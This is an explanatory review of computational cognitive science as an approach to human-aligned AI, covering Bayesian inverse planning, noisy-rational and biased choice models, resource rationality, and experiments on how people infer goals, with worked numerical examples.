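# Computational cognitive science as an approach to human-aligned AI

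## What the approach is and why it might produce aligned AI

Researchers in computational cognitive science write working mathematical models of how people learn, think, act and interpret one another, and test them against human behavior. Given a situation, a cognitive model predicts what people will do, judge or learn. Over the past decade, a group of these researchers has argued that AI systems should contain such models. They argue that a system with a good model of its user could work out what that person wants, believes and gets wrong, and could then help reliably. Their aim is human-aligned AI, meaning AI that acts on what people want and value, within norms they accept, even when people express those wants and values imperfectly.

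An assistant can observe only what a person does and says, which expresses their values imperfectly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A system that had learned from this person's purchases could predict the next one almost perfectly. If it also assumed that the person wants what they buy, it would recommend a cheaper brand or offer to automate the order, which would leave the person worse off by their own standards.

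### The basic tools

In 1982 David Marr, a computational neuroscientist, proposed studying any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level the neurons or circuits that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) compares these levels with flight, where every bird faces the same aerodynamic problem but species differ in how they flap and soar.

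Researchers who model human decisions usually start at the computational level, with a method called rational analysis. They state the problem a person faces, work out the best solution, and predict that people will behave roughly that way. When people behave differently, it often points to a limit on time, memory or attention that the researchers left out of the ideal solution.

Such an analysis results in a generative model, a description of how hidden causes (goals, beliefs) produce what an observer can see (actions, words). Griffiths (2017), in *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, describes it as a set of conditional predictions of the form "if someone wants X, they will do Y." A model that predicts a person's actions from their goals and beliefs is also called a forward model, a term from statistics and engineering.

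For behaviour that unfolds over several steps, the standard notation is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- the states the world can be in, and the actions open to the person;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once the person acts;
- a reward function U, which states as a number how much the person values taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the earlier history. A person who plans well favours actions with high expected utility, which Evans and colleagues write as

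EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of whatever the person goes on to do in the state it leads to. Filling a kettle, for example, brings little immediate reward but has a high value because it leads to tea.

Researchers use "planner" to mean the process that turns a person's reward function and beliefs into actions, whether or not it does so well. Separating the planner from the reward function lets a model represent a smoker who wants to quit. Daily smoking could mean that a person values cigarettes and plans well, or that they value quitting but their planner gives too much weight to the next ten minutes.

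An assistant has to go the other way, from actions back to goals, and Bayes' rule supplies the arithmetic. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand (the prior) times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood). Suppose someone walks into the kitchen wanting either tea or coffee, and the assistant has no idea which, so each goal gets a prior of 0.5. The person fills the kettle. According to the forward model, this has a probability of 0.8 if the goal is tea. If the goal is coffee the figure is 0.3, because this person usually uses the coffee machine but sometimes makes instant. Then

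P(tea | kettle) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The assistant now assigns a probability of 73 per cent to tea and 27 per cent to coffee. If the person next opens a cupboard, an action with a probability of 10 per cent if the goal is tea and 60 per cent if it is coffee, the probability of tea drops to about 31 per cent. An action equally probable under both goals, such as taking out the milk, would not change the assistant's estimates.

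People seem to do something similar when they watch each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers have an intuitive theory that others plan approximately rationally given their beliefs, and that they infer others' mental states from their actions by inverting this theory with Bayesian inference. The same mathematics therefore describes both a method for machines and a hypothesis about human theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and intentions to others.

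A model with two drinks and one kettle can be worked out by hand, but researchers write larger models as probabilistic programs, which are code that contains random choices. Running the code simulates behaviour. Inference software then works backwards from observed behaviour to the hidden choices that would plausibly have produced it. Evans and colleagues wrote their simulated person as two short functions that call each other. One picks an action, favouring those with higher expected utility. The other computes expected utility by simulating the next state and calling the first function to predict what the person would do there. To give the simulated person a bias, the programmer edits a line or two, and the inference software accounts for the bias automatically.

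Programs can also describe how people think about other people. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses a small programming language, memo, to model a woman, Zoe, who hopes to run into Ali at a bar. If they meet, Zoe applies Bayes' rule and concludes that Ali probably works nearby. The next day, her choice of bar depends on that conclusion. A program can nest Zoe's inference inside her later choice, which a single Bayesian network, an older kind of diagram showing variables and their dependencies, cannot do.

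### Three uses of a cognitive model

Claims that AI should draw on cognitive science run together three different proposals, and they have very different consequences for alignment.

The proposal most directly relevant to alignment is to give the assistant a model of its user. The model estimates what that person wants and believes, which is information the assistant lacks. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models of human decisions*, point out that engineers need both kinds of model. A robot sharing a corridor with someone needs a forward model to anticipate where they will walk. To fetch what the person needs, it needs an inverse model to infer that need from their behaviour. People also interpret the robot's movements, so a model of human inference helps its designers predict how a person will interpret a given movement and choose movements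 whose purpose is clear.

A different proposal is to copy the mind's design, so that the machine itself learns and reasons as people do. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that such a machine needs several ingredients: an early grasp of physics and of other people's minds, causal models of the world, the ability to build new concepts out of old parts, and learning how to learn. The attraction is that people learn from little data. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT contrasts language models, which need hundreds of human lifetimes of text, with a child who speaks after a few years. Griffiths gives the example of people who are asked to find out whether A causes B. They assume that a real cause nearly always produces its effect, so they need only a few observations. Both men defend borrowing from the mind by comparing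 it to studying birds, which teaches engineers aerodynamics that they can then use to build a plane.

A machine that thinks like a human will not necessarily serve people, since humans themselves routinely cheat, neglect and exploit one another. Any safety benefit is indirect. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) suggests that people can more easily predict a partner who reasons as they do, so coordinating takes less mental effort. It also notes that reproducing human errors may be counterproductive in mathematics or programming. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) goes further and separates human-centric systems, which people can understand and work with, from human-like ones, which can lead users to think a program has intentions it does not have.

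The last proposal is to run cognitive science experiments on existing AI systems and compare their answers with people's. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments on commonsense reasoning from 100 published papers into a common format and ran them on 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026. It scored each model by R², the squared correlation between the model's average answers and people's, where 1 is a perfect match. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text and 0.43 on video, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 between two halves of the human participants. Larger and newer models matched people more closely, but this improvement was much slower than the same models' improvement at mathematics and coding.

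Choosing what to measure a model against takes some care. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to judge items from nine existing AI benchmarks, and on average people agreed with the official answer only 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so a language model with a perfect score would judge remarks differently from most people.

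Rational analysis can also be applied to machines. Ku and colleagues describe work that started from the problem a language model learns to solve, which is predicting the next piece of text. The researchers predicted from this that a model would do better when the right answer is a common string of words. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97 per cent accuracy when the answer was 30, but 17 per cent when it was 29.

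Measuring how closely a system's judgements match people's can reveal alignment problems but doesn't fix them. A poor fit shows where the system is likely to misread people, while a good fit shows that it reproduces typical judgements, not that it acts in anyone's interest. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) is probably the work closest to alignment. It uses models of how people weigh competing aims in conversation to trace how training decisions shift the same trade-offs in a language model.

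### The argument for modelling the user

The case for building a model of the user into an assistant has three premises: a person's values cannot be observed directly, those values are systematically linked to behaviour, and cognitive science describes that link. If all three hold, a system that uses this description can infer values better than one that doesn't, and can estimate how uncertain its inferences are.

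A lot of commercial software treats clicks as if they revealed users' values, although nearly everyone would agree that values can't be observed directly. Griffiths compared the data science of 2017 to early twentieth-century behaviourism, which set the mind aside and studied only how surroundings map onto behaviour. In data science, the surroundings are the page a user sees, and the behaviour is what the user clicks. He argued that cognitive scientists are experts in the mental processes that link the two.

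Evans and colleagues argue that human errors are systematic, with causes such as persistent false beliefs, poor planning and temptation. They object to the assumption, made by many algorithms, that people choose what is best for them apart from random mistakes, because treating systematic errors as noise leads to wrong conclusions about what people want.

An example with invented numbers shows how wrong a system can be about a smoker who wants to quit. Suppose the system starts at even odds between "wants to smoke" and "wants not to", and assumes that people do what they want on nine days out of ten and slip at random on the tenth. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds for "wants to smoke" by nine, so after three days they are 729 to 1. The system is almost certain and has no way to detect its mistake. A better system also considers the hypothesis that the person wants to stop but craving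 wins on nine days out of ten. Daily smoking is exactly as probable on this hypothesis as on "wants to smoke", so the system stays undecided between the two until it sees other evidence, such as a purchase of nicotine patches. If a smoker who wants to quit has a 0.4 chance of buying patches in a given month, and a contented smoker has a 0.05 chance, one purchase shifts the odds by a factor of eight towards the wish to quit.

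The approach depends most on the remaining premise, that cognitive science can describe the link, and its defenders acknowledge that this is only partly true. Ho and Griffiths report that engineers regularly ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, in a form they can plug into a control system, and that they have to reply that none exists. Expected utility theory yields a prediction for any situation, but people violate it. The many biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s describe people more accurately, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a setting nobody has studied. Resource rationality, the view that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, is the main attempt to combine generality with accuracy.

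So the premise holds only for particular kinds of decision, where good models exist. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), who are outside the group that developed this approach, present one such model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. Like the approach's developers, they argue that standard methods for eliciting preferences miss the heuristics people use. Their model applies a simple learned rule to each feature of a case, then combines the results with a fixed formula. It predicted people's choices about who should receive a kidney at least as accurately as earlier models, and it remained readable. For other kinds of decision, an assistant may be working from a wrong model, which would introduce errors into its inferences.

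Zhi-Xuan's *Research Statement* describes the method as treating people as approximately rational, inferring a probability distribution over their goals from what they say and do, and helping even while uncertain. Helping under uncertainty may matter more in practice than the inference itself. For example, an assistant that assigns a probability of 0.73 to someone wanting tea can safely boil the water if the other drink they might want also needs it, but it should ask before brewing the last of the good tea.

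The argument does not show that an explicit model of the person works better than a large network that has learned the same regularities from data. That has to be tested. Modelling people accurately also does not give a machine a reason to help them. An accurate picture of someone's desires and weaknesses is as useful to a swindler as to a nurse, and Collins and colleagues say that models of people are dual-use. Developers still have to build the assistant to work towards the person's values, as far as it can infer them.

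### Who holds this view, and what they want from a "thought partner"

The researchers who recur in this work are Tenenbaum, Griffiths (now at Princeton), Noah Goodman of Stanford, Mark Ho, and Tan Zhi-Xuan, whom Tenenbaum and Vikash Mansinghka supervised at MIT. Tenenbaum talks mostly about reverse-engineering the mind, which is the design use. Griffiths has worked on how limited computing power shapes human choice, and by 2017 he had linked the study of human rationality to concerns about AI safety. Goodman has studied, with Evans and Stuhlmüller, people whose choices mislead an observer. Zhi-Xuan builds inference algorithms fast enough for an assistant to use while the person is still acting.

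Four of the five, with nine others, wrote *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, the closest thing the group has to a manifesto. It calls for AI systems that are partners in thought and sets three requirements for them, each phrased from the user's point of view.

"You understand me" requires the system to grasp the user's goals, plans, beliefs (which may be false) and limited resources, and to treat an expert, a layperson and a child differently. "I understand you" requires it to act and communicate in ways people can follow. "We understand the world" requires it to be accurate and to share a picture of the task with the user. A system could meet any one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, a medical assistant might know exactly what a doctor is worried about and still be wrong about the biology.

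One of the paper's examples, WatChat, meets both of the first two requirements. Chandra and colleagues built it to answer programmers' questions about why a program produced a surprising result. It infers which misconception about the programming language would have led the programmer to expect something else, then gives an explanation that corrects it.

Collins and colleagues want designers to engineer these properties explicitly, because properties that emerge from training for other purposes may be brittle. Language models can serve as components, for instance by estimating how likely a person with a given intention is to phrase a request in a given way. The paper supports its position with case studies but does not test the whole proposal against a rival. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that some cognitive scientists reject parts of the theory they rely on, and that no medical system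 yet meets their criteria.

Zhi-Xuan's doctoral thesis of 2025, *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, covers a good part of the programme, from inferring goals to learning norms. The work as a whole runs in this order:

1. Write a forward model of how a person chooses, mistakes included.
2. Run it in reverse to infer goals from actions.
3. Add what the person believes, and how those beliefs change.
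4. Interpret what the person says in the light of both.
5. Decide whether to act, ask or wait while the goal is still uncertain.
6. Extend the model from one person to the norms of a group.
7. Test the model against real people, and correct it.

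## Modelling how a person chooses, including their mistakes

Before an assistant can infer someone's goals from their actions, its designers need a forward model, which describes how goals produce actions. This model has to allow for mistakes. If it assumes that people always choose the best option, an assistant that sees someone put salt in their coffee by mistake has to conclude that they want salty coffee. Bayes' rule gives every other explanation a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. The main candidate models differ in what they assume causes mistakes.

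### Boltzmann rationality

The simplest candidate is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with random errors whose size one number controls. It gives an action a the probability

P(a) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(a′))

where U(a) is how much the person values the action and the sum runs over all the actions open to them. If an action has later consequences, expected utility takes the place of U. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. The formula comes from statistical physics, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

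If two options are worth 2 and 1, then at β = 1 their weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the person chooses the better one with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent of the time. At β = 0 the weights are equal, so the person picks at random, with a 50 per cent chance of choosing each option. At β = 3 the person chooses the better option 95 per cent of the time.

The probability of choosing each option depends only on the gap between their utilities. If the options were worth 5 and 2, the person would choose the better one 95 per cent of the time even at β = 1. The rule therefore makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, which is often true of people. It also gives a prediction whenever someone can write down the utilities, and no single odd action can permanently rule out a hypothesis.

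Under this rule, mistakes are random. Each choice is an independent draw, and the better option is always the most likely. The rule doesn't fit mistakes with a lasting cause, like the smoker's craving. Suppose someone underestimates the walk to the station and misses the 8:10 train every morning, although catching it is worth 2 to them and missing it 1. At β = 1 they should miss it on 27 per cent of mornings, and the chance of missing it five mornings in a row is about 1 in 700. Even at β = 0, when both outcomes are equally likely, that chance is only 1 in 32. As with the smoker, a system that uses the rule will infer that the person prefers the later train.

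The first sign that Boltzmann rationality is failing is an error that keeps recurring in the same direction. Another is how people respond to a new option. In the Boltzmann model, a new option adds a term to the denominator, so it must lower the probability of choosing each existing option, whatever the value of β. Yet *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) reports that people sometimes become more likely to choose an existing option when another is added.

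### Building a bias into the planner

When researchers know what causes a recurring error, they can keep the exponential rule and change the quantity inside it. For example, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory replaces each probability p with a subjective weight π(p), and values gains and losses on different scales. Someone who treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5 per cent will value a 1 per cent chance of $100 at $5 instead of $1, so they will repeatedly pay $2 for a ticket offering that chance.

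Evans and colleagues worked with a bias that unfolds over time, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d is worth only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person takes the $100. When both rewards are 30 days further off, they are worth about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person prefers the $110.

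| When the $100 is due | Value of $100 | Value of $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 / 1 = 100 | 110 / 2 = 55 | $100 |
| In 9 days | 100 / 10 = 10 | 110 / 11 = 10 | Either |
| In 30 days | 100 / 31 ≈ 3.23 | 110 / 32 ≈ 3.44 | $110 |

A month ahead, the person plans to wait for the $110, but they change their mind once the $100 is less than nine days away, even though the offer is the same. Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, never produces this reversal because it shrinks value by the same factor each day, so the ratio between the two offers stays the same however far away they are. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't always produce it either. A patient person with k below 0.1 waits for the $110 in every row of the table.

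A person like this makes plans that they will later abandon, and a forward model has to specify whether they know it. Evans and colleagues distinguish two types. A Naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they look from here. A Sophisticated planner correctly predicts that their future self will give in to whatever is close at hand. In the notation of the expected utility formula, with d added for the delay,

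EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The two types differ only in how they predict their next action, a′. The Naive planner uses a delay of d + 1, while the Sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero because the next choice will feel immediate when it arrives. Both types act with the delay set to zero, so only the Sophisticated planner correctly predicts what it will do.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference on a grid of streets with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop, D1 and D2. The shortest way to the café runs past D2. Alice, who is Naive, sets out for the café and ends up eating at D2. Beth, who is Sophisticated and has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the café.

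Some invented numbers show why. Let a donut be worth 10 and the café 24, with k = 1 and delays counted in steps.

| Plan | Steps | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 3 | 10 / 4 = 2.50 |
| Donut at D2 | 4 | 10 / 5 = 2.00 |
| Café, past D2 | 6 | 24 / 7 ≈ 3.43 |
| Café, by the detour | 8 | 24 / 9 ≈ 2.67 |

Alice picks the highest value and takes the short route to the café, which passes D2. At the door of D2 the donut is worth its full 10, while the café, two steps further on, is worth 24 / 3 = 8, so she goes in. Beth foresees that she would do the same. The short route would therefore get her a donut worth 2.00, so her best plan is the detour, at 2.67. If the detour were closed, she would go straight to D1, since she would end up with a donut anyway. If the café were worth more than 30, she could take the short route and trust herself to walk past D2.

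### Inferring the bias along with the preference

An observer sees only the routes, and has to work out the person's tastes and biases together. Evans and colleagues describe each possible person by five components:

- p(s), what the person believes about the state of the world, such as which shops are open;
- U, how much they value each outcome;
- Y, their type: no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated;
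- k, how steeply they discount delayed rewards;
- α, the noise setting, which is their symbol for β.

The program starts by treating every value in a bounded range as equally probable. It computes how likely the observed route would be under each combination of the five quantities, then applies Bayes' rule. It replaces continuous quantities such as k with a grid of values so it can work through all the combinations exactly.

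From Alice's route, the program inferred that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café, but only moderately. In the invented example, the café's value must be between 17.5 and 30. If it were lower, she would have gone to D1 from the start, and if it were higher, she would have resisted D2. A model that assumes near-optimal choice can't explain her route well, because the route is not the best way to either destination.

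Beth's detour is more ambiguous. If a noodle shop on her way is closed and she may not know it, she might have been heading there for lunch and settled for the café. The program kept this explanation alongside the one about avoiding temptation. It paired a liking for noodles with the belief that the shop was open, since the liking explains her route only if she held that belief.

The program differed most clearly from ordinary preference learning when it was given three lunches by the same person, who ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour to get there. It assigned a probability of 0.59, give or take 0.05, to a preference for the café, because someone who likes the café and knows their own weakness has a reason to take the detour. Simply counting choices would suggest a preference for donuts. The probability of a café preference rose further when Evans and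 colleagues lowered the prior probability of very noisy choices. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts, had to treat the detour as noise, and made vague predictions about the next lunch.

A probability of 0.59 is still close to undecided. The program avoided inferring from a two-to-one count that this person doesn't want vegetarian food, but it didn't establish that they do. A cautious assistant would want more evidence before acting on either view.

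### Do people read behaviour this way?

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's route or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested she liked the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, ahead of a wish for variety or a taste for long walks.

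The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and did not specify what Alice or Beth knew. Thirty-one people wrote their own explanations of Alice's route, and 40 did so for Beth's. The program could represent most of these explanations, and its three most plausible kinds were the same as the participants'. Both ranked temptation below simpler explanations, such as not knowing that a closer branch was open. The program ranks it lower because temptation produces these routes only within a narrow range of utilities, as the invented numbers for Alice show.

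In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and 54 per cent of them, give or take 7 points, said the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the program's 0.59, but the first figure is a share of participants and the second is a degree of belief. The margin of error also includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people lean towards the café. It is good evidence that they don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one.

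All three experiments concern how people interpret a figure moving on a map. None tests whether real diners behave like Alice or Beth, or whether a real person would confirm the inferred preference. Evans and colleagues used human judgement as their standard because they considered people experts at reading each other in simple, familiar settings, and they listed finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

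The method's main weakness is that a programmer has to think of a bias before the program can represent it. If someone passes the café because a former colleague works there, a program that models only discounting and false beliefs will still fit the route using the components it has. A high noise estimate can indicate that something is missing, as can an estimate of k that changes from one setting to the next, since a stable trait should not change. A more flexible program can represent more biases, but more combinations of bias and preference then fit the same actions equally well, and behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference without further assumptions.

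### Resource rationality

Researchers can learn a choice rule directly from large datasets of decisions, or look for a common cause of people's biases, instead of adding biases to a model one at a time. According to resource rationality, that common cause is people's limited time, memory and attention.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) introduces the idea with a paradox. Psychologists see people as error-prone, while computer scientists admire how many different problems people can solve. Limited computing power could explain both, because it forces people to use shortcuts. These sometimes fail, but choosing them well lets people solve a wide range of problems.

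Lieder and Griffiths express this as an optimisation over ways of thinking. The best heuristic h for a person to use in a given situation is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost of the time and mental resources that h uses]

The maximum is taken only over heuristics that a human brain can carry out. Ordinary expected utility theory is the special case in which thinking takes no time or effort and any calculation is possible.

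One familiar shortcut, which the economist Herbert Simon named satisficing, is to take the first option that is good enough. Suppose a shopper looks through offers one by one, each equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $10, and each look takes effort that the shopper values at 20 cents. If the current offer is worth $8, the next one has a 20 per cent chance of being better, by $1 on average. Another look would therefore gain an average of 20 cents, just enough to match the effort, so the shopper should accept any offer worth $8 or more. If the effort is valued at $1 instead, that threshold falls to about $5.53. A tired or hurried shopper should settle for less, and an AI assistant that knows this will not mistake a hasty purchase for a strong preference.

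Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have already equipped people with good heuristics for most everyday decisions, and that people use these instead of solving equations each time they choose. They expect the heuristics to fit those decisions imperfectly, because the processes that produce them have limits.

The same objective can describe thinking step by step. Some forward models cap how far ahead a person searches, but in a resource-rational model the person decides after every thought whether another is worthwhile. Thinking then becomes a Markov decision process. The state is the person's current beliefs about their options, and each action is either another computation, which carries a small penalty, or stopping to act on the best option found so far. Ho and Griffiths describe an application to people choosing among three snacks while an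 eye tracker records where they look. The model treats each moment of looking as a noisy reading of how good that snack is. The best policy under this assumption spends more time on the more attractive snacks, because those could still turn out to be the best, and people also look at them longer.

Such a model gives a designer predictions that a choice rule alone does not, including how long someone will take to decide and which information they will probably ignore. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a general notation for models of this kind. The notation includes what a person remembers as part of the model, with its own penalties, and allows the rate at which they discount the future to vary. It drops the assumption, standard in models of choice under uncertainty, that people update their beliefs correctly from everything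 they have seen. The paper's worked examples come from household saving and investment, and it does not test them against human behaviour.

### Leaving things out of the plan

People can also save effort by simplifying the problem itself before they plan. Someone crossing a crowded living room might think about the coffee table and forget the couch. Their plan would work in the room as they picture it, but it will fail if the couch is in the way.

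Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, turned this into a model and tested it with mazes. In their model, a person picks some of the obstacles in a maze to consider, plans a route as if the others did not exist, and then follows that route in the full maze. The value of a particular selection c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here U(π_c) is how well the resulting plan π_c does in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point, and |c| is the number of obstacles considered. An obstacle is worth thinking about only if doing so saves more than one step. With seven obstacles there are 128 possible selections, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. To allow for imperfect selection, Ho and colleagues applied the Boltzmann rule, with β = 10, to what the person thinks about instead of what they do. The chance that a person notices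 an obstacle is the sum of the probabilities of all the selections that contain it.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes and, after each maze, rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. This produced average ratings for 84 obstacles. Ho and colleagues split the obstacles by whether the model gave them more than a 50 per cent chance of being considered, and separately by whether people's awareness of them was high or low. The two splits agreed far more often than expected by chance (χ² = 23.03, p = 0.0000016), with an effect size of 0.52, which is large by convention.

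Ho and colleagues also tested whether people simply remember the obstacles they pass. They designed further mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but still determined which route was best. They asked 78 people which of two locations had held an obstacle, and the model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were. Two control groups did no planning. In one, 88 people looked at the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, while doing an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along the original participants' routes. The model still improved the predictions after Ho and colleagues accounted for what these groups remembered, so looking at the maze and following the route do not by themselves explain the result.

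The model also held up against ten rival explanations, including standard search methods and simple distances on the screen. For each of nine measures, removing the model from a combined analysis worsened the fit the most or second most. How people find a good simplification remains unexplained, since they presumably don't try all 128 selections.

Under a Boltzmann model, a person who walks into a dead end either made a random error or wanted to be there. An assistant that uses the maze model can also infer that the person left an obstacle out of their plan, and that pointing it out would help.

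### Can any behaviour be called rational?

Critics object that resource rationality can explain anything. If someone repeatedly takes $1 when they could have had $2, a modeller can suppose that they would give up $1.50 to avoid the effort of considering the $2 option, which makes the choice optimal. The recommended procedure seems to encourage this, because its last step is for researchers who find a mismatch between model and behaviour to refine their assumptions about the mind's limits and try again.

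Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, argues that for most laboratory tasks it is not hard to find some set of limits that makes people look nearly rational. His example is people who give too little weight to probabilities an experimenter has told them. The same choices could come from deciding optimally with a distorted sense of probability or deciding badly with a more accurate one. These two explanations call for different help from an assistant, because presenting the odds more clearly could correct a distorted sense of probability but would do less for someone who decides badly.

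Lieder and Griffiths present their approach mainly as a method for generating precise hypotheses, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. That answers part of the objection, since a method can be useful even when its starting assumption is only roughly true. But it does not help a designer who needs to know whether a particular model will predict a particular user. To find out, researchers have to fix the costs before they see the behaviour, then test them on tasks that were not used to choose them. Rahnev similarly asks for models with no parameters left to adjust and independent data for every newly proposed limit. He wrote in 2020 that very few papers met the first condition.

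The maze experiments provide substantial but incomplete support for the model. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, with a penalty of one point for each obstacle considered and a fixed noise level. The same model then worked on new mazes designed to expose its errors. It also predicted which obstacles people chose to uncover when they had to move a mouse over each one to reveal it. But nobody had independently measured whether considering an obstacle takes as much effort as taking a step, and all of these tasks were mazes. Ho and colleagues also fit noise settings to the data in a more detailed version of the model, although that version predicted people's responses with fixed settings as well.

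A fixed cost also makes it possible to show that the theory is wrong, and sometimes it is. Lieder and Griffiths report experiments in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and earned points for each correct answer. Researchers could calculate how much evidence a person should gather before answering to earn points fastest. People gathered more than that, the opposite of what a theory of lazy thinking would suggest. A modeller could add a further cost, such as a dislike of making errors, but would then have to show that the same dislike predicts behaviour in other tasks.

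Even a well-tested model of this kind doesn't show whether the behaviour was good for the person. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the approach as a way to study the mind but rejects it as a standard for how people ought to reason. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a new employee will accept the default pension plan, because comparing twelve plans after work takes more effort than it seems worth. But thirty years later, the employee may wish someone had suggested reconsidering.

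## Inferring a person's goals from their actions

Inverse planning runs a forward model in reverse to work out which goal a person has. An assistant that uses it goes through four steps:

1. List the goals the person might have, with a prior probability for each.
2. Simulate how the person would pursue each goal.
3. Score each goal by how probable it makes the action the person has just taken.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by its score, rescale the results so they add up to 1, and repeat from step 2 when the person acts again.

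*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used this kind of inference to model how people interpret each other's actions. In 2009, Baker and colleagues measured how closely such inference matches human judgements.

### Watching a dot in a maze

The experimenters showed 16 people short animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and nine high, leaving a trail as it moved. Three places on the grid were marked A, B and C. A wall rose from the bottom edge, and in some animations it had a gap. The experimenters told participants that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the marked places. They paused each animation partway and asked how likely each destination was.

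A was in the top right corner and B in the bottom right. Suppose the dot goes around the top of the wall. If the wall is solid, this isn't evidence for either goal, since the dot would have to go around to reach A or B. If the wall has a gap, going around is evidence that the goal is A, because a dot heading for B would probably have used the gap.

With some invented distances, the Boltzmann rule shows how strong this evidence is. Let A be 13 steps away around the wall and 15 through the gap, and let B be 15 steps around and 14 through. If each step costs one point and β = 0.5, then

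P(around | A) = e^(−6.5) / (e^(−6.5) + e^(−7.5)) ≈ 0.73

P(around | B) = e^(−7.5) / (e^(−7.5) + e^(−7)) ≈ 0.38

If A and B have equal priors and we leave C aside, the probability of A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.38) ≈ 0.66. That makes A nearly twice as likely as B, and participants rated them about the same way when the dot didn't go through the gap.

Baker and colleagues compared four models of what an observer might assume about the dot. In the simplest, the dot has one fixed goal, and any detour is noise. In the second, the goal can change, with a small probability after each step. In the third, the dot can make one stop on the way to its goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses no memory of the route, in which the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards.

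The comparison covered three tasks, each with new participants. People judged the dot's current goal, judged in hindsight what its goal had been at an earlier moment, or watched several complete journeys and predicted the dot's path from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and people's average answers.

| What the model assumes | Current goal (16 people) | Earlier goal (16 people) | New path (23 people) |
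|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

On the first task, the rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, because a dot's latest movement usually points to where it is going. Their ratings differed just after the dot had gone around a wall with a gap. For a step or two, its movements fitted A and B equally well, so the rule of thumb gave both goals the same rating, but people still favoured A because of the route the dot had taken. If the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely, because it had to explain the whole path with a single goal.

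The third task gives better evidence that people reason about plans. In some conditions, the dot started from several different places and always passed through the same out-of-the-way square. People concluded that the dot wanted to visit that square and expected it to do so again. They were more confident when the detour was longer and when they had seen the dot make it from more starting points. Similarly, someone who walks home past the same bakery from both the office and the dentist is probably buying bread. A model with enough stops could explain any path exactly, but each stop lowers the prior probability of the explanation, so the model includes a stop only if it explains a lot of otherwise odd movement.

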